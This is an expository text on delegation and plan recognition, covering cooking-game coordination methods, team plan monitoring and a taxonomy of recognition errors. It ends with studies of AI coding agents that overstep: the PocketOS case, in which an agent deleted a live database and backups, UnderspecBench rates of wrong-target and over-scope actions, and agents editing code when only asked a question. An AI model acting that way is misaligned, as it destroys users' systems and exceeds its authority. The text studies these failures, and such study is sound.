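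In *Too many cooks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020) developed Bayesian Delegation, a method for teammates that can't communicate. Each agent infers from everyone's actions who is doing what, then chooses its own sub-task without giving or taking orders.

The agent first lists every possible allocation of agents to sub-tasks. Ana and Ben have two sub-tasks, mixing the batter and making the coffee, so there are four allocations. Either one can mix the batter while the other makes the coffee, or they can both do the same sub-task.

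It then gives each allocation a prior probability. An allocation gets zero if it includes a sub-task that can't start yet, such as frying a pancake before there is any batter. The others get more weight if the agents could finish their sub-tasks sooner.

After every step, the agent updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule:

P(allocation | history) ∝ P(allocation) × Π P(actions at step t | situation at step t, allocation), multiplied over the steps t.

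The observer computes the likelihood of the actions by inverse planning. The likelihood of each teammate's action is proportional to e^(βQ), where Q measures how much the action helps complete the sub-task the allocation gives that teammate. As before, β represents how efficiently the observer expects others to act.

Suppose Ben takes a step towards the coffee machine. He would do this with probability 0.6 if he were making coffee and 0.2 if he were mixing batter. Ana's last step fits both sub-tasks equally well.

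| Allocation | Prior | Likelihood of Ben's step | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana batter, Ben coffee | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.45 |
| Ana coffee, Ben batter | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Both batter | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Both coffee | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.30 |

Finally, the agent picks the most probable allocation and does its own part, so Ana mixes the batter. If her sub-task differs from Ben's, she predicts his movements and plans around them. If they share a sub-task, she imagines a single planner controlling both of them and carries out the actions it would assign her. She repeats the process at the next step, and resets the priors whenever someone finishes a sub-task or a new one becomes possible.

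Ana calculates all this as an outsider would, using only what both agents can see and ignoring what she privately intended. This gives Ben a good chance of reaching the same answer, but he may not, because each agent estimates the Q values separately and with some randomness.

### Results in the cooking game

Wang and colleagues tested Bayesian Delegation in simulated kitchens based on the video game *Overcooked*, where agents chop ingredients, put them on plates and deliver the dish. They used three kitchens and three recipes, and ended each run after 100 steps if the agents hadn't finished. The table compares teams in which every agent used the same method. A shuffle is an action that undoes the previous one, such as putting down something just picked up.

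| Method | Steps, two agents | Steps, three agents | Sub-tasks completed, two agents | Shuffles, two agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Delegation | 35.3 | 34.5 | 98% | 1.0 |
| Uniform priors (all allocations start out equally likely) | 50.4 | 56.8 | 94% | 5.3 |
| Fixed beliefs (no updating from actions) | 37.6 | 41.3 | 95% | 2.6 |
| Divide and conquer (no shared sub-tasks) | 71.6 | 67.2 | 61% | 13.1 |
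| Greedy (ignores teammates) | 71.1 | 75.9 | 57% | 17.2 |

With two agents, most of the benefit came from the prior. Removing it added about 15 steps, while removing the updates added only about two. Two agents that both know which division of labour is quickest can often adopt it without watching each other. Watching mattered more with three agents, where removing the updates added about seven steps.

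The divide-and-conquer and greedy agents did especially badly in a kitchen split in two by a counter. Neither agent could make the dish alone, so they had to pass ingredients across the counter, but these methods cannot represent two agents working on the same sub-task.

Wang and colleagues also paired agents that used different methods. A greedy agent and a Bayesian Delegation agent took 58.9 steps on average, compared with 71.1 for two greedy agents. But across all partners, pairs with a Bayesian Delegation agent averaged 48.3 steps, and pairs with an agent using the uniform-priors version averaged 48.8. That difference is smaller than the standard error of either average, so the experiment doesn't show that Bayesian Delegation is the better partner.

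In another experiment, 45 people watched six scenes of two agents cooking and judged what each was doing. Their judgements matched Bayesian Delegation's probabilities more closely than those of any other method.

With this method, an agent that has passed its ingredient across the counter still can't tell that its part of a shared sub-task is over and the rest is up to its teammate, so it can't start preparing for the next sub-task. Wang and colleagues expect larger groups to need hierarchies, norms and conventions.

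### Both, neither, or back and forth

Before Ben's first step, the two ways of splitting the work were tied at 0.3. Suppose Ana breaks the tie by assuming that she is on batter and Ben is on coffee, while Ben assumes the reverse. Both reach for the mixing bowl, so they duplicate one sub-task and nobody makes the coffee, even though neither miscalculated.

The outcome depends on how they interpret each other's move. Suppose each reacts only to where the other is heading and assumes that two people never share a sub-task. Ana sees Ben at the bowl, infers that he has taken the batter and turns to the coffee machine. Ben makes the same inference about her and does the same. They meet at the coffee machine, each gives way again, and they can keep switching between the two tasks.

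Bayesian Delegation can escape this mismatch because it allows both agents to work on the same sub-task. Suppose both step towards the bowl, and each step again has a probability of 0.6 if the agent is working on the batter and 0.2 if it is working on the coffee. The probability that both are working on the batter rises to 0.47, while the probability of each way of splitting the work falls to 0.24. They mix the batter together and then make the coffee, which is slower than splitting the work but still completes the breakfast.

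Agents can also get stuck because neither gives way. In Wang and colleagues' kitchens, the greedy and fixed-belief agents often reached a point where one held a plate and the other held the lettuce that had to go on it. An agent can carry only one thing, so one had to put its object down, but neither did. Bayesian Delegation agents could break the deadlock by yielding when this brought a sub-task closer to completion.

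Whether yielding helps depends on what the other agent expects. If Ben always heads straight for the bowl and Ana expects him to step aside, they collide. If each expects the other to keep going, both step aside. *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) reports that teams of language-model agents coordinate worse when their members reason about each other to mismatched depths, because an agent can think too much about its partner as well as too little. The paper's adaptive agent estimates its partner's depth of reasoning from their earlier interactions and uses that to predict the partner's next action. It coordinated successfully in tests on a repeated matrix game, two navigation tasks and a version of *Overcooked*.

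### Relying on someone who has other plans

Weak delegation, which involves no request or agreement, can fail when the client misjudges what the other agent intends. For example, Ana leaves the plates to Ben, who always lays the table on Saturdays, but today he plans to go out as soon as the coffee is ready.

All six of Falcone and Castelfranchi's conditions for weak delegation still hold, because those conditions describe only Ana's goals and beliefs. The recognition error is therefore Ana's. Ben hasn't misunderstood a request, as a contractor might, or broken a promise.

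Ana's false belief that Ben will lay the table matters because relying on him includes the goal of not doing the job herself. The belief would do little harm if she meant to lay the table anyway. If Ben is relying on Ana in the same way, each of them makes the other's belief false, although either would have laid the table if they hadn't been counting on the other.

Watching Ben can correct Ana's mistake, but perhaps not in time. If Ana starts out 95% sure that he will lay the table, the effect of watching him depends on when he would normally start. Suppose that when he does lay it, there is an 80% chance that he has started by nine o'clock and a 99% chance by ten past. If he hasn't started by nine, her estimate falls only to 79%, so she may well keep waiting. If he still hasn't started by ten past, it falls to 16%, but by then the pancakes are getting cold. The stronger Ben's habit, the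 more evidence Ana needs before she stops relying on it.

If Ana and Ben had jointly committed to having the table laid for breakfast, Ben would have had to tell her when he found that he couldn't do it, but weak delegation doesn't require him to.

### Comparing teammates' plans

Teammates can also watch for signs that they no longer agree on what they are doing. Kaminka and Tambe developed a method for this in *Robust Agent Teams via Socially-Attentive Monitoring* (2011), after their simulated helicopter pilots kept failing in ways that human observers noticed quickly but the pilots did not detect.

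In one failure, a scout and two attackers were supposed to fly to a point where the attackers would land while the scout went ahead to find the enemy. One attacker's sensor missed the point, so it flew on with the scout. In another failure, the scout found the enemy and called the attackers forward, but one didn't receive the message and stayed behind indefinitely. Each pilot assumed the others were coordinating with it because nobody had told it otherwise.

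In Kaminka and Tambe's method, each monitoring agent uses a plan library to list the plans that fit each teammate's behaviour. It then chooses one plan for each teammate and compares these with its own, starting with the most general plans. If two agents have different plans where the team should share one, the monitoring agent reports a failure.

One action can fit several plans. The scout flies forward whether or not it has noticed the meeting point, so an attacker can't tell which plan the scout is following. Kaminka and Tambe tried two ways of choosing between plans. One assumes as much agreement among teammates as the observations allow, and the other assumes as little as possible. They tested both on all eight combinations of agents that could miss the meeting point. The team disagreed about the plan in six of these and agreed in the two where everyone or no one noticed the point.

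| Monitor | Assumption | Disagreements detected, out of 6 | False alarms, out of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attacker | Most agreement | 4 | 0 |
| An attacker | Least agreement | 6 | 2 |
| The scout | Most agreement | 6 | 0 |

Kaminka and Tambe proved that a monitor that assumes the most agreement among teammates never raises a false alarm, and one that assumes the least never misses a disagreement, as long as its list of possible plans always includes each teammate's true plan. They also proved that a single monitor can't have both guarantees if it chooses only by the amount of agreement. If a teammate behaves identically under two plans, the monitor observes the same behavior whether the teammates agree or not, so any fixed rule gives the same answer in both cases.

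The scout did better than the attacker because the attackers' behaviour was more revealing. They fly until they notice the meeting point, then land. This suggests a simple solution, in which all agents watch their teammates and assume the most agreement consistent with what they see. If, for every pair of plans, at least one team member visibly behaves differently under the two, and the others watch that member, at least one agent will detect each disagreement and none will raise a false alarm. The helicopter team met this condition for its four main team plans. When a team doesn't meet it, two agents can follow different plans while each believes they agree.

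A monitor can detect a disagreement even when it misidentifies a teammate's plan. When both attackers missed the call to come forward, the scout wrongly inferred that headquarters had ordered them to halt, but it still knew that they weren't coming. To repair the problem, however, a team needs the right explanation. When one attacker missed the meeting point and kept flying, it could infer from its teammate's landing that the teammate must have noticed the point, and then land too. In an earlier paper, *I'm OK, You're OK, We're OK*, Kaminka and Tambe warn that quietly adopting a teammate's plan can cause a loop if the teammate adopts yours at the same time, much as Ana and Ben kept swapping places.

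Comparing plans reveals only disagreement. If all three pilots miss the meeting point, they fly on in perfect agreement and no monitor reports anything.

When a team has divided up its work, the danger is that two members have the same plan. In some of the helicopter missions, the pilots had to take turns appearing from behind a hill to shoot, so it was a mistake for two of them to have the shooting plan at once. The guarantees are reversed in such cases. Assuming the most agreement detects every duplicated plan but can cause false alarms, while assuming the least causes no false alarms but can miss duplicates. The guarantee for a team whose members all watch each other doesn't carry over, so Ana and Ben can't rely on it to detect that they are both mixing batter.

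Kaminka and Tambe also measured how long disagreements lasted in simulated soccer, using records of the players' actual plans. In games lasting 6,000 time units, the defenders on their 1997 team took an average of 57.5 units to agree on a new plan without communication and 6.8 with it. For the 1998 team, the averages were 13.0 and 4.0. They credit the later team's better view of the game, which helped players pick the right plan without hearing from their teammates. Communication significantly improved the 1997 team's results, but the smaller improvement for the 1998 team could have been due to chance.

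### Several teams at once

All these methods assume that the agents know who is on their team. Suppose two friends join Ana and Ben, and the four split into pairs to make pancakes and a fruit salad. Someone who walks in has to infer both who is working with whom and what each pair is making.

Thomas and colleagues addressed this problem in a simulated world of blocks, where four agents worked in two teams of two and each team had to build a particular stack. Their method sped up the search, and by the end of each of the 20 recorded runs, its top hypothesis had the correct teams and both correct goals. This held even when each step had a 20% chance of having its actions replaced with random ones.

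It identified the teams much sooner than the goals. The correct teams ranked first after an average of 1.6 steps, but the full answer took 6.4 steps in runs that lasted 7.0. With the most random actions, it took 7.2 steps out of 8.4. A helper that waited for the full answer would have known early which agents to watch together, but would have had almost nothing left to help with.

The test made the teams unusually easy to identify. There are only three ways to divide four agents into pairs, compared with 1,092 possible goals for each team. Each team also had its own workspace, so an agent could reveal its team as soon as it moved a block.

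In Ana's kitchen, both pairs would share the counter and the knives. Someone making fruit salad might tidy up for five minutes because the other pair has the only sharp knife. The method scores each team separately, so it could wrongly count the tidying as evidence about what the fruit-salad pair is making. Thomas and colleagues leave shared resources, larger teams and incomplete observations to future work.

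## How recognition errors turn into delegation mismatches

Mistaking pancakes for a cake, or one red key for another, is an error of belief that becomes a delegation mismatch only if it changes the task the helper takes on. A helper can be quite wrong about Ana's breakfast and still bring her the milk she asked for. But even a helper that intends only to do what she asked can do something else because of a recognition error. Whether an error causes a mismatch depends on what the error is about and how far the helper intends to go beyond the request.

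### From the intended task to the act

Between Ana's intention and the helper's act there are several points at which the task can change:

1. The client means to delegate a task, x.
2. She expresses it in words or gestures, or relies on the situation to make it clear.
3. The contractor infers a task, x̂, from what she expressed and from whatever else it knows.
4. The contractor adopts a task, x′, which may or may not be the one it inferred.
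5. The contractor acts.

Falcone and Castelfranchi compare x directly with x′. They can leave out x̂ because they consider only contractors that have understood the request, so x̂ = x. If a contractor can misunderstand the request, a difference between x and x̂ is a recognition error, and a difference between x̂ and x′ is a decision by the contractor.

A contractor that sincerely intends literal help adopts whatever it believes the client delegated, so x′ = x̂. If it has inferred the wrong task, then

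x′ = x̂ ≠ x,

and there is a delegation mismatch even though the contractor never decided to depart from the request. Good intentions don't help here, and neither does skill. A helper that thinks Ana wants a cake and bakes very well will just produce a better cake.

A task consists of an action and a result, so the contractor can get one right and the other wrong. Suppose Ana asks a helper, "Could you heat the milk?" She wants it lukewarm for the batter, but the helper thinks it is for coffee and heats it almost to boiling. The helper heard her correctly and understood the action, but misunderstood the result she wanted.

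Two differences can also cancel out, so a good result doesn't prove that the helper understood the request. For example, Ana wants ordinary milk, but the helper mishears her and thinks she asked for oat milk. It then decides on its own that ordinary milk would make better pancakes and chooses that instead, so she gets what she wanted.

In the oven example, the helper infers the right task but has a false belief about the surrounding plan, and relies on that belief when it decides to add something. If it had given only literal help, the milk would have arrived whatever it believed about the cake. So a recognition error can affect what the helper does either through the task it infers or through the beliefs that guide what it adds or changes.

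Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, propose a similar chain for investigating harm caused by AI agents. They sort an agent's errors into observation, understanding, decision-making and execution. In their example, a coding assistant asked to add the payment service Stripe to a website might overlook existing code and plan a duplicate, or misunderstand what a subscription involves and write no code for recurring billing. It might also build its own card form when a safer one is available, or leave out error handling. Only the misunderstanding about subscriptions is clearly a mistake about what the client wants. Ezell and colleagues list unclear user intention separately, as a condition outside the agent that makes such mistakes more likely. They also stress that they use these categories to describe observable flaws, without assuming that the agent has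 a human-like mind.

### Eight errors and what they look like

In each row of the table below, the helper is trying to do what Ana wants. The last column gives the level of help an onlooker would see if they knew Ana's plan and assumed the helper knew it too.

| Error | Usual cause | Example | Level of help it resembles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong goal | Two goals share their first steps | Ana says of the batter, "You can cook that now", and the helper bakes it as a cake | Hyper-critical help, as if the helper had decided that a cake would be better for her |
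| Right goal, wrong plan | The helper knows a different recipe | Ana says, "Get the eggs ready." Her recipe needs the whites whisked separately, but the helper beats the eggs whole | Critical help |
| Right plan, wrong object | A description fits several things | Ana asks for "the flour", meaning plain flour, and the helper brings wholemeal | Critical help |
| Wrong boundary of the delegated share | Nobody has said where the helper's part ends | Ana asks for the ingredients, and the helper mixes them too | Over-help, or sub-help if the helper draws the boundary too narrowly |
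| Wrong degree of discretion | The request doesn't show which details are firm | Ana asks for the blue bowl because it fits the mixer, and the helper assumes that any bowl will do | Critical help, or sub-help if the blue bowl is dirty and the helper wrongly thinks it may not bring another |
| False beliefs ascribed to the client | The helper misjudges what Ana knows | Ana wants the sour milk for fluffier pancakes. The helper assumes she hasn't noticed that it is sour, and brings fresh milk | Critical help |
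| A goal that changed after the helper inferred it | The helper stops checking | Two guests cancel, and the helper goes on making batter for four | Over-help |
| A plan only partly recognised | Some steps have left no evidence yet | Ana says, "Get breakfast ready." The helper recognises the pancakes but not the coffee | Sub-help |

Critical help comes up most often because many of these helpers get the general purpose right but a detail wrong, and an accidental substitution looks just like a deliberate one. The same recognition error can look like different kinds of help, though. Inferring the wrong goal looked like over-help when the helper brought the milk and turned on the oven, but it looks like hyper-critical help when the helper puts the batter in a cake tin.

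In practice, misreadings tend to be plausible. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied conversations in which software developers visibly pushed back against AI coding agents. In one case, the developer asked for pagination, wanting separate pages with explicit navigation, but the agent built infinite scroll, which loads more items as the user moves down the page. Both designs show a long list a bit at a time, so the agent understood the broad goal but chose the wrong means.

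A plausible mistake is harder for the helper to notice than an absurd one. Pollack, in *A Model of Plan Inference*, imagines someone who wants to talk to Kathy and therefore asks how to stand on his head. The listener can't think of any plan that connects the two, so a reasonable reply is "Huh?" A listener that finds no plan knows that it hasn't understood. The agent that built infinite scroll had no such signal, because it had found a plan that made sense, though for a different website from the user's.

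Acting on the wrong object is easy to confuse with doing more than necessary, but a benchmark of software operations records the two errors separately. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents jobs such as deleting stale branches of a code repository or rolling back a release. They wrote 32 versions of each instruction, varying how clearly it stated the action, how precisely it identified the object and how far the consequences could spread. In the vaguer versions, a phrase such as "the old one" fitted several candidates. A program then compared the system before and after the agent acted. It recorded a wrong target if the agent had acted on an unintended object, and excessive scope if the agent had done something broader or more destructive than necessary. An agent can exceed the scope even with the right object, for instance by using a command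 that deletes the intended file and everything next to it.

Ji and colleagues changed only the wording and kept the environment and the correct action the same, so any rise in mismatches comes from the step between expression and inference. Vaguer descriptions of the target led to sharply worse actions. But the correct target stayed the same even when the words no longer identified it. In those cases, the agent's avoidable error was acting on a guess, since any listener that guessed would sometimes have been wrong.

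A boundary error can do far more damage than a wrong object. In the PocketOS incident of 2026, which Ji and colleagues describe from press reports, an agent was working on a task in a company's staging environment, a copy of its systems meant for testing. It deleted the live production database and the backups, disrupting the car rental businesses that depended on them. The user had meant the task to stay in staging, but nothing in the instruction enforced that limit. The deletion alone doesn't show whether the agent believed its task extended to production or made an error about the world by mistaking production for staging.

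An agent can also misjudge whether a user wants an answer or an action. Tang and colleagues found agents that treated a question or a request for an explanation as permission to edit the code. A developer who asks why a function retries three times may only want to know the reason. An agent that mistakes the question for a complaint will remove the retries, which looks like over-help from an agent that answered the question and then chose to do more.

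Discretion differs from the boundary in that it concerns decisions rather than actions. For Falcone and Castelfranchi, a contractor has discretion about a task when the client has left it some decision about that task. Ana's helper can know that its job is to fetch one bowl but be wrong about whether it may choose which one. In a small share of the episodes that Tang and colleagues studied, an agent's usual habits overrode an explicit preference. For example, developers asked for minimal scripts, and agents added checks for unusual cases to data that had already passed validation. This was a recognition error about discretion if the agent took "minimal" as a rough wish, but not if it understood the limit and ignored it.

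In the sour milk example, the helper can go wrong by misjudging what Ana believes. Bringing fresh milk instead of sour is critical help if she doesn't know that the milk has turned, but a mistake if she does. A helper who wrongly assumes that someone knows a relevant fact can also give help that is too literal. Pollack describes a computer user who wants to stop Tom from reading his mail file and asks how to restrict it to members of the faculty. Tom is the system manager, and file permissions don't apply to system managers. If the user left out his reason, a respondent who assumed he knew about Tom's privileges would infer some other purpose and simply give him the command, which would answer his question but wouldn't stop Tom from reading the mail.

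Goals often change during longer tasks. Tang and colleagues note that developers refine their requests turn by turn, and often change direction when they see what the agent has produced. The helper's own work can therefore make its earlier inference about the goal out of date. Since goal adoption lasts only as long as the client has the goal, a helper that continues with the old one is no longer helping, even if it hasn't detected the change. Agents can also make the opposite mistake and drop a part of the request that still holds. Some in the study went back to an earlier visual style, or deleted something the developer had asked them to keep.

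When a helper misses part of a plan, often nobody has made a mistake. A client who delegates one step has no duty to explain the rest, and the helper can do that step well without knowing the rest. Missing part of the plan matters when the helper has also been delegated steps it hasn't recognised, such as making the coffee, or when its step affects other steps. For example, a helper that doesn't know about the coffee may put all the milk in the batter.

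These errors also occur together. Tang and colleagues found signs of misread intent in almost two-fifths of the episodes in which an agent went beyond its task on its own initiative. Both errors occur in the oven example too.

Some mismatches look like plan-recognition errors but have other causes. One agent in the study had a tool for taking screenshots but declined to take one. To the developer this was sub-help, but the agent had misjudged its own abilities, not what the developer wanted.

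### Why more ambitious help needs more recognition

Literal help requires a correct belief about what Ana asked for. Over-help also requires knowing what comes next in her plan and whether someone else is already doing it. Critical help requires a belief about the purpose of her request, so that the helper can judge whether a different action would achieve the results that matter. The helper must also believe that it is allowed to make the change. Hyper-critical help depends on Ana's wider interests, including some she isn't thinking about.

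The helper that leaves the milk in the fridge and reminds Ana to fast for a blood test is relying on at least four beliefs: that the test is today, that it requires fasting, that Ana has forgotten, and that the pancakes are for her and not for Ben. Suppose each belief has a probability of 0.95. If they are independent, the probability that all four are true is

0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81.

If the beliefs aren't independent, the probability that all of them are correct can be anywhere between 0.80 and 0.95. It can't be higher than the probability of the least certain belief. A helper that just brings the milk only needs to have understood the request, and has a 95% chance of that if its belief about the request is as reliable as the others.

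The higher beliefs are usually less reliable, because the client gives less direct evidence about them. Cantucci and Falcone's *A Cognitive Approach to Model Intelligent Collaboration in Human-Robot Interaction* gives the example of a visitor who asks a museum robot to take her to a room with a famous Picasso. The robot might suggest the Michelangelo room instead, because the Picasso room is crowded and her profile mentions the Italian Renaissance. It might recommend a break at the bar because a sensor has detected low blood sugar, or call a doctor because her heartbeat is dangerously irregular. Each suggestion could be excellent, but an interest in the Renaissance doesn't mean she would give up the Picasso, which may be the reason she came.

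An agent may base such a suggestion on little information about the user. In a pilot study reported in *Autonomous Critical Help by a Robotic Assistant* (Cantucci and Falcone, 2022), a robot profiled each museum visitor by their favourite artistic period, the periods they had no interest in, and how much detail they wanted. From this profile it attributed beliefs and goals to the visitor, weighed them against the curators' aims, and chose a tour that could differ from the visitor's stated preference.

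Literal help can still go wrong, because the helper has to work out what the request means and often needs the surrounding plan to do so. When the person in the grid game asked for one red key and had two red doors in her way, the helper that ignored her plan brought too few keys. A cautious helper can use its beliefs about the plan only to interpret the request, which is less risky than using them to decide what else Ana would like.

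Help that rests on fewer beliefs is also not always worth more. Four uncertain beliefs may justify reminding Ana about a blood test, because she loses little if one of them is false. They are a weaker reason for refusing to give her the milk. Falcone and Castelfranchi accept a similar trade-off when they note that a contractor able to solve problems and choose between solutions is less likely to do exactly what the client expected.

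### When clients object

Falcone and Castelfranchi give two broad reasons why a client may oppose help that departs from her request. The first is that the help may interfere with her goals, either through poor coordination or because she expects different results from the action. The second is that the contractor may not be entitled to take that initiative. Not all of these reasons apply when the contractor has misunderstood the request.

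Mistaken changes to a plan can cause poor coordination just as deliberate ones can. A plan has many steps, often divided among several agents, and changing one step can interfere with the others or waste work. If a helper puts the coffee milk in the batter, the coffee goes without, whether the helper misread the plan or meant to improve it. If anything, mistakes make interference more likely, because a helper that understands Ana's plan can check whether a change interferes with her other steps, but one that has misread it will check against the wrong steps.

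Only some errors involve a disagreement about results in Falcone and Castelfranchi's sense, where the client knows or believes that the contractor's action won't have the results the contractor expects. Ana and the helper disagree in this way if the helper beats the eggs whole and expects light pancakes. If the helper bakes the batter as a cake, they may agree entirely about what the oven does but differ about which result Ana wanted. She can resolve that difference by telling the helper what she wanted.

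Role and status are the hardest to carry over. Falcone and Castelfranchi define a contractor as entitled to do something when both parties have common knowledge that the client is committed not to oppose the action or be astonished by it. One party's false belief can't create common knowledge, so a helper that wrongly thinks Ana has put it in charge of breakfast exceeds its authority while believing it has not.

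Ana can fairly object in that case, but she can't fairly accuse the helper of putting its judgement above hers. The accusation makes even less sense if the helper brought wholemeal flour because it misunderstood which flour she meant, since it didn't think it was making a decision. With errors about the boundary or about discretion, the accusation is partly right, because the helper did decide something that was Ana's to decide, though it didn't know this.

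A single mistake about a role can cause several mismatches. Castelfranchi and Falcone (2002), in *Conflicts within and for Collaboration*, reduce roles to classes of delegated tasks. If so, a helper that thinks it is the cook, when Ana has taken it on as an assistant, has a false belief about a whole class of tasks. It will mix the batter today and change the menu tomorrow, and correcting the first mistake won't necessarily prevent the second.

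Surprise alone is a poor sign that someone objects to a result, even though being entitled to a result rules out being astonished by it. In the museum experiment by Cantucci and colleagues, most visitors were pleasantly surprised by their tour. On a scale from −5 (bad surprise) to 5 (good surprise), ratings averaged 3.49 for the critical tour and 3.25 for the literal tour.

The client also has a recognition problem, because she sees the helper's act but not the task it inferred. Cantucci and Falcone expect four kinds of conflict when a robot serves interests that the user didn't mention: she may not understand what it is doing, doubt that it is acting for her benefit, find its behaviour unacceptable, or deny that it is entitled to make such a proposal. They are describing deliberate help, but a robot that has misheard can provoke the same reactions. If Ana takes an honest mistake for interference,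 she may forbid the helper to make substitutions, even though it had been making them well, and leave its mistake about what she is cooking uncorrected.

### Errors by the client

A delegation can go wrong before the contractor infers anything. The client may ask for something that doesn't serve her purpose, or may ask for the right thing in a way that this contractor won't understand.

The first kind of error can do harm without any mismatch. If Ana asks for yeast because she wrongly believes that pancakes need it, and the helper brings yeast, the helper has adopted exactly the task she delegated, but her plan is wrong. Falcone and Castelfranchi therefore include inappropriate delegation among the causes of conflict. A helper that sees the problem has to choose between giving her what she asked for and what she needs.

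Pollack's definition of a plan shows what the contractor has to look for. A person has a plan if she intends to perform a set of acts to achieve a goal and believes that she can perform each act, that together they will achieve the goal, and that each plays a part in it. It is still her plan if those beliefs are false. One kind of flaw is an act that nobody can perform. In the mail file example, the system may have no way to restrict a file to faculty members, and a helpful respondent could suggest a password-protected directory instead. The other kind is an act that is possible but won't achieve the goal, as when Tom can read the file anyway because he is the system manager.

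The respondent finds either flaw by comparing the questioner's beliefs with its own. Pollack's model assumes that the respondent treats its own beliefs as complete and correct. She considers this reasonable for a system that answers questions in a narrow field, but not for conversation in general. Outside such a field, a disagreement shows only that one of the two is wrong. Tom may have changed jobs last week, or Ana may have a yeast pancake recipe that the helper has never seen. If the helper then "corrects" Ana, it turns a sound delegation into a mismatch.

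The other kind of client error is a wrong model of the contractor. Ana might ask for "the usual pan", forgetting that the helper started this morning, or say "Get breakfast ready" to a helper that can follow a recipe but can't choose one. Falcone and Castelfranchi point out that open delegation presupposes trust in several abilities, including finding a plan, choosing among alternatives, persisting and checking the result. A client can misjudge just some of these.

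Responsibility for checking is especially easy to leave unclear, because clients often delegate it without saying so. Suppose Ana asks the helper to make the batter and assumes the helper will taste it, while the helper assumes Ana will. Neither does, so nobody notices that the salt is missing until someone eats the first pancake. Both have the same batter in mind, but each has a false belief about who is responsible for tasting it.

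If a careful listener with the same information would have made the same inference, such an error is mainly due to how the client expressed the task. The contractor is at fault for misinterpreting her when the evidence made her meaning clear. In many cases both are partly responsible, since the client could have said more and the contractor could have asked.

Sometimes neither the client nor the agent is at fault, because the client had not yet settled the detail. The developer who asked for pagination may not have realised they wanted separate pages until they saw the infinite scroll that the agent had used to fill the gap in the request.

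## How often AI agents misread intent or exceed their task

Four studies published in 2026 give some idea of how often AI agents make these errors. One is a benchmark with the right action fixed in advance. The other three use records of real coding sessions, user complaints and incident reports. None gives a rate for agents in general, because each counts different things out of a different total.

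### Vague instructions in a controlled test

Ji and colleagues released the UnderspecBench benchmark in July 2026. It covers 69 families of tasks in DevOps (building, releasing and running software), each based on a documented incident, a known security flaw or the documented behaviour of a tool. Each family has an instruction written in 32 versions, which makes 2,208 prompts in all. The versions combine four levels of clarity about the action, four levels of precision about the target and two levels of possible damage. A mistake stays contained at the lower level of damage but can spread through a shared or live system at the higher level.

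The agents worked in isolated containers and could run commands without asking for confirmation. Ji and colleagues call the two kinds of overstepping Wrong Target (acting on an unintended object) and OverScope (doing something broader or more destructive than necessary). OverScope also covers acting outside the area the agent had authority to change. A run counted as a Safe Success only if the agent performed the intended action without overstepping.

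Ji and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's Codex-5.1-mini and DeepSeek-v4. Each model ran in OpenCode, a program that lets a model run commands and edit files. Haiku also ran in Anthropic's own program, Claude Code, and Codex-5.1-mini also ran in OpenAI's own program, Codex. None of these models is among the strongest as of December 2026, so current agents may do better or worse.

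| Agent | Acted (share of all runs) | Overstepped (share of all runs) | Overstepped (share of runs in which it acted) | Asked a question (share of all runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 in OpenCode | 47.7% | 27.9% | 58.5% | 38.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code | 48.4% | 27.0% | 55.8% | 44.5% |
| Codex-5.1-mini in OpenCode | 57.5% | 32.2% | 56.0% | 10.5% |
| Codex-5.1-mini in Codex | 48.1% | 32.6% | 67.8% | 31.8% |
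| DeepSeek-v4 in OpenCode | 83.0% | 46.3% | 55.8% | 1.7% |

The agents overstepped in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted, but in 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs, because they often stopped without acting. Agents can rank differently on the two measures. DeepSeek-v4 overstepped in more runs than any other agent, but when it acted, it was no more likely to overstep than Haiku in Claude Code. This was because it acted far more often, which also gave it the highest rate of Safe Success, at 36.8% of all runs.

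Neither range is an estimate of how often agents overstep in ordinary work. All 32 versions of an instruction count equally, and three-quarters of them leave some doubt about the target. Each task also has only one correct action, so an agent gets no credit for a defensible alternative. Ji and colleagues describe the benchmark as a stress test of agents working without supervision and don't offer its rates as predictions for workplaces where people approve risky steps.

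### Overreach that starts with the wrong object

The clarity of the target mattered most. The next table covers only runs in which the agent acted, pooled across all five agents.

| Result | Target named in full | Most ambiguous target |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Success | 67.9% | 8.6% |
| Wrong Target | 9.6% | 75.1% |
| OverScope | 31.4% | 87.0% |

Vague instructions might tempt agents to do more than they were asked, but most of the increase in OverScope came in runs that were also Wrong Target. Every run in which the agent acted was either a Safe Success or an overstep. With the target named in full, 32.1% of these runs were oversteps, but the Wrong Target and OverScope rates add up to 41.0%, so 8.9% must have been both. With the most ambiguous target, 91.4% were oversteps and the two rates add up to 162.1%, so 70.7% must have been both.

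After subtracting the overlap, 22.5% of runs with a clear target involved an agent exceeding its scope without acting on a wrong object. That share fell to 16.3% when the target was ambiguous. The whole increase in OverScope therefore came from runs in which the agent also acted on a wrong object.

A wrong guess about what the user meant can count as exceeding the scope, even if the agent was trying to do exactly what the user asked. Suppose Ana tells a helper to throw out "the old yoghurt", meaning hers, and the helper throws out Ben's. Ana had no authority over Ben's yoghurt, so the helper has done something she could not have delegated.

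The agents' logs fit this explanation. Ji and colleagues found that when the target was unclear, agents picked a plausible object they could see and acted on it without confirming which one the user meant.

The two columns cover partly different runs, because agents acted less often when the target was ambiguous (59.5% of runs versus 70.9%). Across all runs, the share that overstepped still rises from about 23% to about 54%.

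Even when the instruction named the target in full, agents went too far in almost a third of the runs in which they acted, mostly without touching a wrong object. Some of those instructions were still vague about the intended action. As the action went from clear to vague, Safe Success fell from 50.9% to 29.4% of the runs in which agents acted, and OverScope rose from 47.3% to 66.3%. How clearly the target was named had a larger effect. Ji and colleagues suggest that an agent can often recover from vague wording if only one object fits, but can't recover from a missing target by acting.

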